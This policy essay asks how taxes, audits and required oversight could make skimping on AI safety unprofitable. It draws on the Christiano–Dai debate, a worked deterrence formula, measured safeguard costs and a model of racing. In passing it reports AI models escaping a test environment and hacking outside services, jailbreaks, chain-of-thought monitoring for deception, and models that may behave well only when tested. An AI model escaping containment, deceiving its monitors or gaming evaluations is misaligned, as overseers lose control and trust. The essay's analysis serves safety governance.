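# Taxing and auditing unsafe AI projects: how to make skimping on safety cost more than it gains

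## The proposal and the condition it must meet

Companies that build advanced AI systems spend part of their money and time on safety. They test a model before release, pay people to review what it does, monitor it with other software, and hold back changes until someone has checked them. The reviewers' and evaluators' hours, computing power and waiting time that this work takes are a project's oversight resources. A project that uses fewer of them may undercut or get ahead of a competitor that uses the full amount. One family of policy proposals would remove that advantage by taxing openly unsafe projects, paying for safety work or requiring it, and inspecting projects closely enough that cheating brings no profit. Even a developer that cared only about money would then do the safety work, because skipping it would cost at least as much as it saved.

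Skimping means doing less safety work or oversight than the required standard to save money or time. Open skimping is admitted by the project or visible to anyone, and a government can tax it directly. In concealed skimping, the project pretends to comply, so someone must find the skimping before there can be any penalty.

### Why a developer would skimp

A carmaker that skimps on brakes loses customers and pays damages. AI developers face the same pressures over ordinary faults, but these pressures weaken as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it owns and a disaster would harm many people who never dealt with it. The developer keeps the whole saving while others bear most of the risk, which economists call an externality. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) argues that safety is expensive, especially when it requires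 keeping a human in the loop. He adds that safety that lowers the risk of human extinction is also a common good, and that developers lack a proper incentive to invest enough in it.

A developer with some concern for safety may still skimp. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* includes the case of a developer that accommodates its safety-minded stakeholders up to some cost threshold, starting with the measures that reduce risk most per unit of cost. Such a developer does real safety work, but nothing ensures that it does as much as the people exposed to the risk would want.

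The strength of the temptation to skimp on safety depends on what safety costs. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an undated essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, offers a way to measure that cost. Christiano calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as any other system people could build with available technology. He calls it safe if it applies its efforts as its users would want, and in particular if they keep effective control of the money and influence it acquires. He measures efficiency crudely, by comparing the system's cost with that of the most efficient system that can do the same task. He measures safety by the fraction of the system's output that the user can expect to capture, with the rest going to other ends.

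The efficiency gap is how much cheaper, faster or more capable an unsafe project is than a safe one doing the same work. Some writers call it the "safety tax" or the "alignment tax", which Christiano's 2020 talk *Current work in AI alignment* describes as the cost of insisting on AI systems that are aligned with human values. These names can be confusing here, because no government collects this tax and safe projects bear it, while the proposal would tax unsafe ones.

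In Christiano's simple model, a system's output is proportional to its efficiency and is divided between the user and whatever else the system pursues. Safety is the fraction that goes to the user, so the user receives efficiency multiplied by safety. Suppose a perfectly safe system runs at 90 per cent efficiency, while an unsafe rival runs at full efficiency but diverts 5 per cent of its output to other ends. The safe system yields its user 0.90 and the unsafe one 0.95. A user who considers only the return will knowingly choose the unsafe system, and any damage from the diverted 5 per cent may well affect someone else.

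Christiano also lists motives other than profit for using unsafe systems. Some users may share the aims that an unsafe system pursues, or value the spread of intelligence or complexity for its own sake. Others may be trading with someone who has such aims and will subsidise the system. A penalty set to cancel the profit is less certain to deter these people, but it would still slow them down. That matters because the danger described in the Arbital essay is that unsafe investments, if they earn more, will take a larger share of the world's resources each year. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that society could handle an efficiency gap of 10 per cent, but that it probably could not handle a tenfold one.

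### How the proposal arose

The idea of using taxes and audits to close the gap came up in an argument about how to build a powerful AI that acts well while many questions of moral philosophy remain open. Wei Dai considered this problem in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, a post published on the discussion site LessWrong by 3 August 2013. He placed Christiano's ideas among the "black-box" designs, in which the AI draws on human minds to settle philosophical questions although its builders do not understand how humans settle them.

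Christiano defended his designs in the comments, where Dai doubted that anyone could test them safely. Dai also asked how Christiano would stop others from using the same powerful components in a less safe but more straightforward and "efficient" way. Christiano replied that his systems could probably come within a small factor of the best attainable efficiency, and surely within a factor of two. He said he would count a large loss of efficiency as a failure.

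In Christiano's designs, the AI tries to satisfy the judgement of an overseer, a person who approves or rejects what it does. The same design could therefore be fairly safe or quite unsafe depending on the overseer, since one who worries less will approve riskier modifications. Christiano had suggested that safe projects would stay competitive through greater economies of scale and by offering unsafe projects less favourable terms of trade. Dai later asked how safe projects could shut out unsafe ones if everyone used the same basic design and only the overseers differed.

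Christiano made the proposal in his answers to this question. The answers seem to date from 2015, about two years after the post, because one of them uses the period from year 0 to 2015 as an example of a very long stretch of economic growth. He presented them as unusually wild speculation, meant to give the flavour of what a society could do, and he doubted that any one measure he could foresee would turn out to be important.

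Christiano first suggested a very small tax, with redistribution that favours safe projects at least slightly. Everyone can pay the same rate. Suppose that safe and unsafe projects each produce half of all output, that the unsafe ones have an advantage of 1 per cent, and that the government takes 2 per cent of everybody's output. If it gives back 2.5 per cent of their output to the safe projects and 1.5 per cent to the unsafe ones, the budget balances and the unsafe projects lose their advantage. His own example of well-directed redistribution was money that goes to humans.

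Christiano also proposed rules that make every project bear all or most of the overhead of safety, for instance through a minimum level of human involvement, so that projects could not save money by skipping it. When Dai objected that regulators would struggle to identify unsafe projects, Christiano shifted the emphasis from punishing projects to the cost of oversight. He suggested examining what oversight consumes in a project that is 99.9 per cent safe. If the expense comes from human overseers, or from pauses while the work waits for them, the state can require every project to use that resource or can provide it free out of taxes. A requirement raises the unsafe project's costs to the level of the safe one's, while free provision lowers the safe project's costs. Either measure closes the gap without regulators having to judge anybody's intentions.

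For cases that this does not cover, Christiano suggested inspection through periodic high-intensity audits, AI systems that oversee AI projects, and human auditors who are legally required to stay in close, continuing contact with the work. A high-intensity audit is a rare, deep inspection with access to staff, records, models and computing logs. The aim, in his words, is that "the price of evading detection eats up the efficiency benefits of unsafety".

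He also mentioned softer pressures. Honest people may be less happy to work for or trade with those they expect to be malicious, and engineers might build AI technology that is awkward to run without oversight, for example because its designers or the police keep a role in overseeing it. He granted that all of these measures become less plausible as the gap widens. For small gaps, he thought it very likely that a majority could prevail over the unsafe projects if it cared enough to try.

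### Why a project that gains must differ

Underneath these measures lies one argument, which Christiano gave in a few sentences. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A project that imitates a safe project perfectly does all the same oversight, with the same costs and the same delays. It saves nothing.
2. A project that does enjoy an advantage must therefore behave differently somewhere. Normally it skimps on oversight.
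3. The difference is observable, so a tax, a rule or a wary trading partner can respond to it.
4. The project can try to hide the difference, but hiding has a cost, and the more extreme the methods, such as moving to a friendlier country or dealing on a black market, the easier they are to identify.
5. Regulators can therefore succeed without making evasion impossible. They need only make it cost as much as the gap is worth, and for a small gap a small cost is enough.

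Christiano illustrated the opening steps with a group of people who love complexity for its own sake and would happily see an AI pursue it. If they oversee their project exactly as people with ordinary values would, their unusual tastes give them no advantage. He also conceded that people can subvert any form of oversight and evade any tax. They already do so today, and they often have to give something up to do it.

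Dai doubted that it would cost much. He wrote that someone could copy an AI built to Christiano's design, edit the code or configuration files to name themselves as overseer, and remove the mandatory checks. Christiano called this a straw man, since both of them could think of technical and regulatory barriers that were harder to get around than a line in a configuration file. He suspected that they disagreed because they had different efficiency gaps in mind.

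A perfect imitator saves nothing, almost by definition. The argument depends mainly on the word "observable". An inspector with full access to the building can observe things that a tax office or a competitor cannot, and the argument shows only that there is some difference to find. Dai's original case, in which two projects have the same design but different overseers, shows how hard that difference might be to detect. Both projects could employ the same number of reviewers for the same number of hours, while one project's reviewers approve changes that the other's would refuse. The lenient project gains from those approvals, and a rule about minimum human involvement would not remove that gain. To catch it, an auditor would have to re-judge a sample of the approved changes.

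Dai raised three doubts about the scheme as a whole. First, he thought the gap was far larger than the 1 per cent or less that Christiano had in mind, because explaining an improvement to a cautious overseer and waiting for the answer could take more work than inventing it. Second, he thought "unsafe" was hard to define when setting a penalty, because caution is a matter of degree. Third, he thought outsiders could hardly tell who was skimping, because they might notice a project advancing faster than its resources would suggest but could not rule out innocent explanations.

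### The deterrence condition

Christiano left his test in words. Turning it into arithmetic shows where each of Dai's doubts would bite.

A developer that wants only to make money has three options. It can do the required safety work and earn a baseline profit. It can skimp openly and gain an extra profit, g, from lower costs and earlier arrival. The government then taxes the open skimping, which leaves the developer ahead of the baseline by g minus the tax.

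Or the developer can skimp in secret. It still gains g, but it has to spend or forgo something to stay hidden. It may keep a second set of records, buy less efficient equipment that attracts no notice, or avoid hiring people who might talk. It bears this concealment cost, c, whether or not anyone investigates. With probability p, somebody finds the skimping and proves it in time for the penalty to apply. The developer then loses F, which covers all its losses from being found out, including fines, lost market access, damages and delay. On average it loses pF to the penalty, so concealed skimping leaves it ahead by g − c − pF.

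Safe work is the best of the three courses, or at least as good as the others, when neither kind of skimping leaves the developer ahead. This gives the deterrence condition:

- for open skimping, the tax must be at least g;
- for concealed skimping, c + pF must be at least g.

Both parts have to hold, because a developer will choose whichever option costs it less. If the tax is high but audits are weak, it will skimp on safety and hide it. If audits are strict but the tax is low, it will skimp openly and pay the tax. The condition also assumes that the developer cares only about average gains and losses. A developer that especially fears a large loss would comply at a lower p, while one that expects to go bankrupt before paying the full F would comply only at a higher p.

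If audits are the only way to detect skimping, then p = a × d, where the audit rate, a, is the chance that auditors inspect the project in a given period, and the hit rate, d, is the chance that an audit finds skimping that is there. If c and F stay the same, yearly audits that catch skimping one time in five therefore deter it no better than audits every five years that always catch it.

An invented developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion makes this concrete. Take the audit period to be one year.

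| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from skimping | g | $1,000 million ($400 million of costs saved, $600 million from arriving earlier) |
| Concealment cost | c | $200 million |
| Penalty | F | $2,000 million |
| Hit rate of an audit | d | 0.8 |
| Detection probability | p | to be found |
| Audit rate | a | to be found |

The tax on open skimping has to be at least $1,000 million. For concealed skimping the condition is 200 + 2,000p ≥ 1,000, and hence

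p ≥ (1,000 − 200) / 2,000 = 0.4.

With a hit rate of 0.8, the audit rate must be at least 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The regulator has to audit this developer every second year on average, at times the developer cannot predict. At a detection probability of 0.3, the developer would expect to lose $800 million by hiding and to gain $1,000 million, so it would skimp. At a detection probability of 0.5, it would expect to lose $1,200 million, so it would do the safety work.

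The necessary detection probability depends heavily on the other quantities. If the penalty doubles to $4,000 million, the probability falls to 0.2 and an audit every fourth year is enough. Raising the cost of hiding from $200 million to $600 million has the same effect. If hiding costs the full $1,000 million, concealed skimping does not pay even when nobody is ever caught, because the cost of hiding cancels the benefit. This is the simplest case of Christiano's test. Audits are still needed, because a developer that expects no inspection has little reason to spend anything on concealment.

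Dai's doubts correspond to particular terms in the condition. If outsiders cannot recognise skimping, d is low. If nobody can say what counts as unsafe, auditors may find a shortfall and still fail to prove an offence, which also lowers p. A large efficiency gap raises g. Even if auditors visit the developer every year, a hit rate of 0.8 limits p to 0.8, so concealed skimping costs at most 200 + 0.8 × 2,000 = $1,800 million on average. No schedule of audits would therefore outweigh a gain of $2,000 million at these values of c, d and F.

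## Estimating what a project gains by skimping

A regulator that underestimates g will set the tax and the penalty too low, and developers will go on skimping at a profit. The estimate has to cover time as well as money:

g = K + m × v,

where K is the direct cost saved on staff, computing power and evaluations, m is the number of months by which the project arrives earlier, and v is the extra profit from arriving one month earlier.

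An accountant with access to a developer's books could work out K fairly closely. The number of months is harder to establish, because skipping work saves time only if that work holds up a release. Monitoring software that runs alongside a model uses computing power but may not delay the release. An evaluation that must finish before release may cost little and still take three weeks. If two such evaluations run side by side, skipping one may save no time. The value of a month is the most uncertain term, since it depends on how customers and competitors would respond to an early release.

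For the invented developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the $400 million of saved costs might consist of $250 million for computing power, $100 million for staff and $50 million for evaluations. The other $600 million might come from releasing a model two months early, if the model adds $300 million a month to profits. The total gain, g, is then $1,000 million, or 5 per cent of yearly revenue. A mistake about the timing could change this estimate a lot. If skimping saved four months instead of two, g would be $1,600 million, and the detection probability needed to deter it would rise from 0.4 to (1,600 − 200) / 2,000 = 0.7.

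### How large a gap society could tolerate

Christiano thinks society could probably handle an efficiency gap of 10 per cent but not a tenfold one, because growth compounds. In his Arbital essay he estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the relative influence of unsafe projects by between 30 and 1,000 every decade, depending on whether one starts from average economic growth or from the returns on other investments. Even a very small group of unsafe investors would soon matter to the whole world, and only tight controls could stop them. Christiano is sceptical of such drastic controls. If the gap were small, he thinks informal pressure might be enough. Regulation would also be easier, since the most efficient jurisdictions could act without a worldwide agreement and would only have to make unsafe projects slightly harder to run.

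In his exchange with Dai, Christiano added that society could more or less "wait it out" if the gap were only 1 per cent. The arithmetic is short. Let unsafe projects start with 10 per cent of the economy while the rest of the economy grows by a factor of G. If the growth rate of the unsafe projects is higher by a fraction δ, they grow by a factor of G^(1+δ) over the same period, and their share becomes

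0.1 × G^δ / (0.1 × G^δ + 0.9).

An advantage of 1 per cent means, for example, growing at 3.03 per cent a year when everyone else grows at 3 per cent. After thousand-fold growth, G^δ is 1,000^0.01, or about 1.07, and the unsafe share has risen from 10 per cent to about 11 per cent.

| Growth advantage of unsafe projects | Their share after the rest has grown 1,000-fold | Growth of the rest before they reach half of the economy |
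|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 11% | about 10^95-fold |
| 10% | about 18% | about 3.5 billion-fold |
| 100% | about 99% | 9-fold |

Christiano found it implausible that the situation with AI would stay the same while the economy grew a thousandfold. That much growth takes about 234 years at 3 per cent a year, but would take only ten if AI caused the economy to double every year.

The calculation also covers only one danger, the gradual transfer of wealth and influence to unsafe projects. A project with 1 per cent of the economy could still cause an accident that kills people everywhere, and waiting does not protect against that. So a gap that is tolerable by this measure may still be worth closing.

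### Dai's reasons to expect a larger gain

Dai doubted the 1 per cent figure after imagining an AI that modifies itself, because explaining an improvement could take more work than inventing it. An incautious overseer would approve the change at once and save all the work of explaining it.

Christiano answered that even a cautious overseer would rarely ask for an explanation. He had originally suggested checking about 1 per cent of decisions, but he now thought the rate could be far lower. If the overseer demands an explanation once in 10,000 times, even one that takes 100 times as many resources as the work itself adds only 1 per cent to the average resources used. Other AI systems could carry out the early stages of each check. He thought the main problem in a fast-moving world would be the delay while a human responds.

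Dai was not satisfied, because even when nobody checks a decision, the AI has to predict what the overseer would have said, and he could not see how it would do so for 1 per cent of the cost. He also expected the AI to keep running into everyday ethical questions and to lose time on each. Christiano replied that the AI could take a good action and prepare its arguments only if someone selected that action for review. He guessed that people acting on his behalf today would have needed to ask him a dozen or so ethical questions to get things basically right.

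He conceded that checks can be rare only if the AI can find a policy that the overseer will predictably approve. If the AI cannot anticipate its overseer, the checks have to be frequent, and the cost moves towards Dai's estimate.

Their other disagreement was about how savings turn into profit. A company with sales of $100 and costs of $95 earns $5. If it cuts its costs by 1 per cent, it earns $5.95, or 19 per cent more. Dai expected AI to magnify this effect. He argued that because AI systems can be copied, few customers would hire one that is 99 per cent as efficient as the best when they could have a copy of the best. A developer that gained a 1 per cent edge by skimping could then win most of the market, and g would be many times the costs it saved.

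Christiano agreed that profits rise faster than productivity. But he said this happens only to a project that trades extensively with the rest of the world, since most of its revenue must come from sales and its customers must be able to tell that it is cheaper. Such a project is much easier to regulate than a secret one. His reply has some merit, because the developers with the most to gain would also be the most exposed to taxes and lost market access. But it does not reduce g, and a regulator that counted only saved costs would still set the penalty too low.

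### What safeguards have cost in practice

Dai and Christiano were guessing. Developers have since published some measurements, mostly of safeguards that operate while a model answers its users.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the clearest series of figures. It built classifiers, which are separate AI models that read conversations and block harmful ones. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, reports that the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing power used to answer requests and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports a similar increase in computing power, about 25 per cent, from using a smaller Claude model to screen a larger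 one.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needs only 3.5 per cent as much computation as the older one. A simple detector called a probe screens every conversation by reading the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model has already computed on the way to each word. The probe passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5 per cent of the total, to a separate classifier that needs more computation. An intermediate design that screened conversations with a small classifier instead of a probe needed 27.8 per cent as much as the older system.

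Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1 per cent. The two figures agree fairly well, since 3.5 per cent of 23.7 is about 0.8. In a trial on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the new system refused 0.05 per cent of requests. It was also harder to defeat, as testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older system.

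The improvement is large by Christiano's cost-based measure of efficiency. Counting only the computing power that serves users, a model with the old filters was about 81 per cent efficient (1 / 1.237), and a model with the new ones is about 99 per cent efficient. Suppose the invented developer spends $6,000 million a year on such computing before it adds any filter. Switching off the old filters would save about $1,420 million, which is more than the whole g in the example. Switching off the new ones would save about $60 million. A penalty based on the 2025 figure would be far larger than the 2026 saving would justify, so a regulator has to keep its estimate up to date.

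These numbers come from the company that sells the product, and they cover one safeguard against one kind of misuse. They leave out the wages of the people who designed and attacked the filters, and the attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version alone. They also omit the slower work of checking what an AI does when it acts on its own. The full efficiency gap must be larger than 1 per cent, but we can't tell from these papers how much larger.

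OpenAI has studied what developers give up for a different safeguard, reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). A second AI can search this text for signs of cheating or deception. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that the search generally works better when the model reasons at greater length. Instead of running a large model with brief reasoning, a developer can run a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be about as capable and much easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. Spending that extra power on the large model would give slightly better results, but the model would be harder to monitor. They call this forgone performance a "monitorability tax".

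For *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training used amounts of computing power that differed by up to a factor of a hundred, and compared how easy the models were to monitor at equal levels of capability. It trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be chance. The paper gives no single percentage for the cost and does not count the time users spend waiting for longer reasoning. A regulator could use the study to identify a likely form of skimping, in which a developer switches to a larger model that writes down less of its reasoning, but would have to measure the saving itself.

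### What the 2026 pauses may have cost

A developer that holds back training loses time rather than computing power. OpenAI did this in 2026 after a serious incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

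Some work stopped for longer. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, and according to its *Path to Astra* it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs in September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted on 7 August that the pause in developing Astra, the company's next major model, could delay the model's release.

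OpenAI's announcements do not give the cost of the pause, but a rough ceiling is easy to calculate. A company with annualized revenue of $40 billion would lose about $1.5 billion (40 × 2 / 52) if it sold nothing for two weeks. OpenAI kept selling its existing products and continued other research during the pause, so its immediate loss must have been much smaller. If a new model would raise revenue by a fifth and the pause delayed it by exactly two weeks, the company would lose about $300 million in sales. It could also use some of the idle computing power for other work.

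However, the ceiling covers only sales lost during those two weeks. A competitor that used the time to win customers permanently could cost the company far more. Fear of falling behind may explain why promises to pause are hard to keep. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it rolled back the commitment in February 2026.

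### The value of coming first

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure how much of AI companies' hurry comes from competing to be first. The paper models three identical companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest is used to serve customers.

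Faster research brings the end of the period closer, but it leaves less time to learn how to control the more capable systems. A catastrophe at any of the companies destroys the value of all three. If there is none, each company keeps a basic value, B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize, Π. A company's expected payoff is therefore

(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for late arrival) × (B + Π × chance of winning).

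Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's total value at the end. When all three companies are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one company is a year ahead of the other two, its chance rises to 55 per cent.

In Gan's model, a company will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger by enough, and Gan calls the necessary reduction the hurdle. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. If a common rule delays all three companies together, their chances of winning don't change. They lose only the 0.25 per cent a month by which they discount later income, so the hurdle is 0.25 per cent.

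A company that slows down alone has more to lose. It gives up the same 0.25 per cent and also about 2.5 per cent of its expected payoff through worse odds of winning. In return it removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by slowing together. A month of general delay would therefore have to reduce the hazard by three times 2.75 per cent before the company would choose to wait. In Gan's notation, with N companies, a discount rate r, a prize share π and a contest strength κ, the hurdle is

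Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%,

or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8.25 points. Another 0.5 comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality, the harm to the other companies that each one ignores when it speeds up.

| Situation in Gan's model | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
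|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the share that is best for all three jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The probability of catastrophe is 69 points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first cuts it by 63 points, or 91 per cent of the difference. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger that its research adds, removing the contest accounts for only 39 per cent. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent. When he starts from a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the difference if removed first and 20 per cent if removed second, or 44 per cent on average. So on average, the contest supplies most of the incentive to race when the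 danger is very high, but less than half of it in the milder case.

Gan acknowledges that all of this is illustrative. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research. He then set the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour, so the contest's large contribution to the hurdle follows mostly from the assumption. No contest strength produces that behaviour if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent. The companies in the model also earn nothing from customers along the way, and such income might well change how fast they want to go.

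Gan concludes that audits do not slow the race if companies can still set their own pace. He applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Each company still chooses its own pace under the accord, so its hurdle remains 8.25 per cent. More safety work does help in Gan's model, where the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent if every company puts 25 per cent of its computing power into safety instead of 5. But the companies also raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent at their customers' expense, which undoes some of the benefit. With the same safety effort and a common rule on research, the probability is about 4 per cent.

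One company's restraint achieves little in the model either. When one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is about a quarter of the one the common rule achieves. Gan models lasting restraint, so the result is weak evidence about a two-week pause, but it suggests why a company might be reluctant to extend one.

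The verdict applies to audits that check safety effort alone. If the required standard also includes a minimum evaluation period before each release, or a limit on the computing power that goes into capability research, enforcing it also limits speed. The deterrence condition then has to include the value of a lead, which can be very large. In Gan's model, arriving two months early is worth about 5.5 per cent of a company's expected payoff, before counting the extra danger to the company itself. Suppose the invented developer's stake is worth $200 billion. Its two months would bring in about $11 billion instead of $600 million, raising g to $11.4 billion. Even with an audit every year and a hit rate of 0.8, the penalty would have to be at least (11,400 − 200) / 0.8 = $14,000 million, or 70 per cent of the developer's yearly revenue. The example's g of $1,000 million therefore fits a market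 in which an early release brings sales forward without deciding who will lead.

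## Deciding what counts as unsafe

A tax or an audit needs a standard that two inspectors would apply the same way. Dai doubted that anyone could write one, because caution is a matter of degree. Christiano had agreed earlier in their exchange that, with no time pressure, the safest course would be to use no AI at all, perhaps for a very long time. Every AI project is unsafe by that measure, and Dai asked where a regulator would draw the line.

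Lawmakers also have to decide what counts as unsafe. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a US federal law does not define "severe risk", as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the blueprint. Without a definition, a regulator would struggle to prove that a developer had created a severe risk.

### What 99.9 per cent safe would mean

Christiano proposed picking a level of safety, such as 99.9 per cent, and making the oversight needed to reach it cost little compared with skipping it. He measured safety by the user's expected share of the output, so a 99.9 per cent safe system that produces $1,000 million of value would divert $1 million from the user on average.

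That average could describe a system that constantly leaks 0.1% of its output or one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking everything. Christiano notes in the Arbital essay that many futurists expect safety to be very close to either 0 or 1, in which case a figure in between mainly reflects uncertainty about which it is.

No auditor can measure this number directly today. To measure a steady leak, the auditor would have to know what the user wanted from each piece of work and separate diverted effort from ordinary waste. Rare disasters are hard to rule out because, even if every test were independent, it would take about 3,000 without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Tests of a single system are not independent, however, and a system that recognises a test might behave well in all 3,000. Christiano also warns that many unsafe systems may not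 fit his model.

His proposal avoids part of this difficulty, because nobody has to measure each project's safety. Experts would estimate how much oversight the chosen level requires, and inspectors would check whether each project uses that much. But if the experts' estimate is too low, every project can comply and still be unsafe. The regulator also has to decide what the inspectors should check.

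### Inputs and procedures

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has urged governments to treat any model trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) as high-risk. It reasons that highly capable models need far more computation than others and that computation is measurable. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, lawyers for a fictional developer, Unicorn AI, can tell that a new law covers the company because its next training run will use about four times the legal threshold and it spent well over $100 million on training the year before. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would have the law cover large developers instead of particular models or uses, which would make the law harder to escape by dividing the work among several smaller models.

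A regulator can use these thresholds to decide whom to examine, but they do not separate careful developers from careless ones. A rule about how a developer divides its computing power comes closer to doing that. For example, Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the AI Futures Project's plans, report that the group suggests companies use 80 per cent for serving customers and 20 per cent for research and development. Such a rule would also limit speed, although 20 per cent is still far above the research share that is best for all the companies together in Gan's model.

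Inspectors can compare the declared split with chip counts, electricity use and customers' bills. A developer could still comply on paper by selling computing time to a subsidiary that does its research. It could also stop a training run just under the threshold and improve the model later with methods that aren't counted. Input rules also burden some harmless projects, such as a huge weather-forecasting model, and miss a small developer that has found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power.

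Procedural rules require specific steps, such as an evaluation before release, a minimum number of human reviewers or a waiting period. They are the closest to Christiano's idea of requiring oversight resources. Inspectors can check compliance from timesheets, logs and test reports. But a developer can run the required test with poor prompts and few attempts, so that the model appears less capable than it is. The developer can also give reviewers so many decisions that they approve most of them without reading them.

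Sometimes a developer argues that a test does not apply. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article, describes how xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a score of 71.9 per cent on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The score was above xAI's threshold, but the company said that the threshold did not cover a model designed for coding. The article objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater for models that act on their own, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just below the threshold. That score is harder to interpret, because it could result from a real improvement or from tuning the model to the test.

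Procedural rules can also penalise a developer that has found a better method, since it must still pay for the required one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in older industries. Energy, petrochemical and transport companies used to show that their products were safe by following specific design rules. After accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of the whole system.

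### The developer's own framework

A regulator could instead hold each developer to its own promises. AI companies began publishing safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do if they find them, in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. Four more joined later, and twelve have now published one. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to supply one.

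*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51 per cent.

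The commitments were often too vague to enforce. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies hedged important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final decision. They also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise.

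A company that adopted all the best practices of its peers would score 75 per cent on governance, which covers who decides and who checks, but only 28 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. An inspector could then establish who had approved a release, but often not whether the company's framework allowed it. The study is limited because its scoring required judgement and covered what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. Its benchmark also came from an earlier framework by Campos, one of the study's authors, and colleagues.

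A developer can also avoid a breach by changing its promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. In *The Frontier Scenario*, the government approves each framework against minimum standards and publishes it, so that Unicorn cannot quietly revise it. Without such a minimum, enforcement mostly catches developers that made precise promises and fell just short of them. A developer that promised only to take appropriate steps is much safer from prosecution, which would give other developers a reason to make vague promises too.

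### Estimated risk with a cap

The remaining option is to limit the danger itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest a rule that an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They consider this more principled than the usual capability threshold, which specifies what a model can do but not how much harm would follow.

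A developer can use a safety case to show that it meets such a limit. Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In nuclear power and aviation, the developer typically writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a regulator or board uses it to decide. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument otherwise. The developer must explain why its test results make the risk acceptable, not just list the tests it completed.

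Their illustrative case sets the limit at a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No record of past use could confirm a risk that low, so the developer has to estimate it from smaller claims. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how to break the argument into parts, give each a probability and combine them into an overall estimate. For instance, a developer might multiply the chances that someone tries to misuse a model, that the safeguards fail and that the attack then succeeds. If the developer halves all three estimates, the overall estimate falls to an eighth of what it was, although a reviewer may find none of the changes unreasonable.

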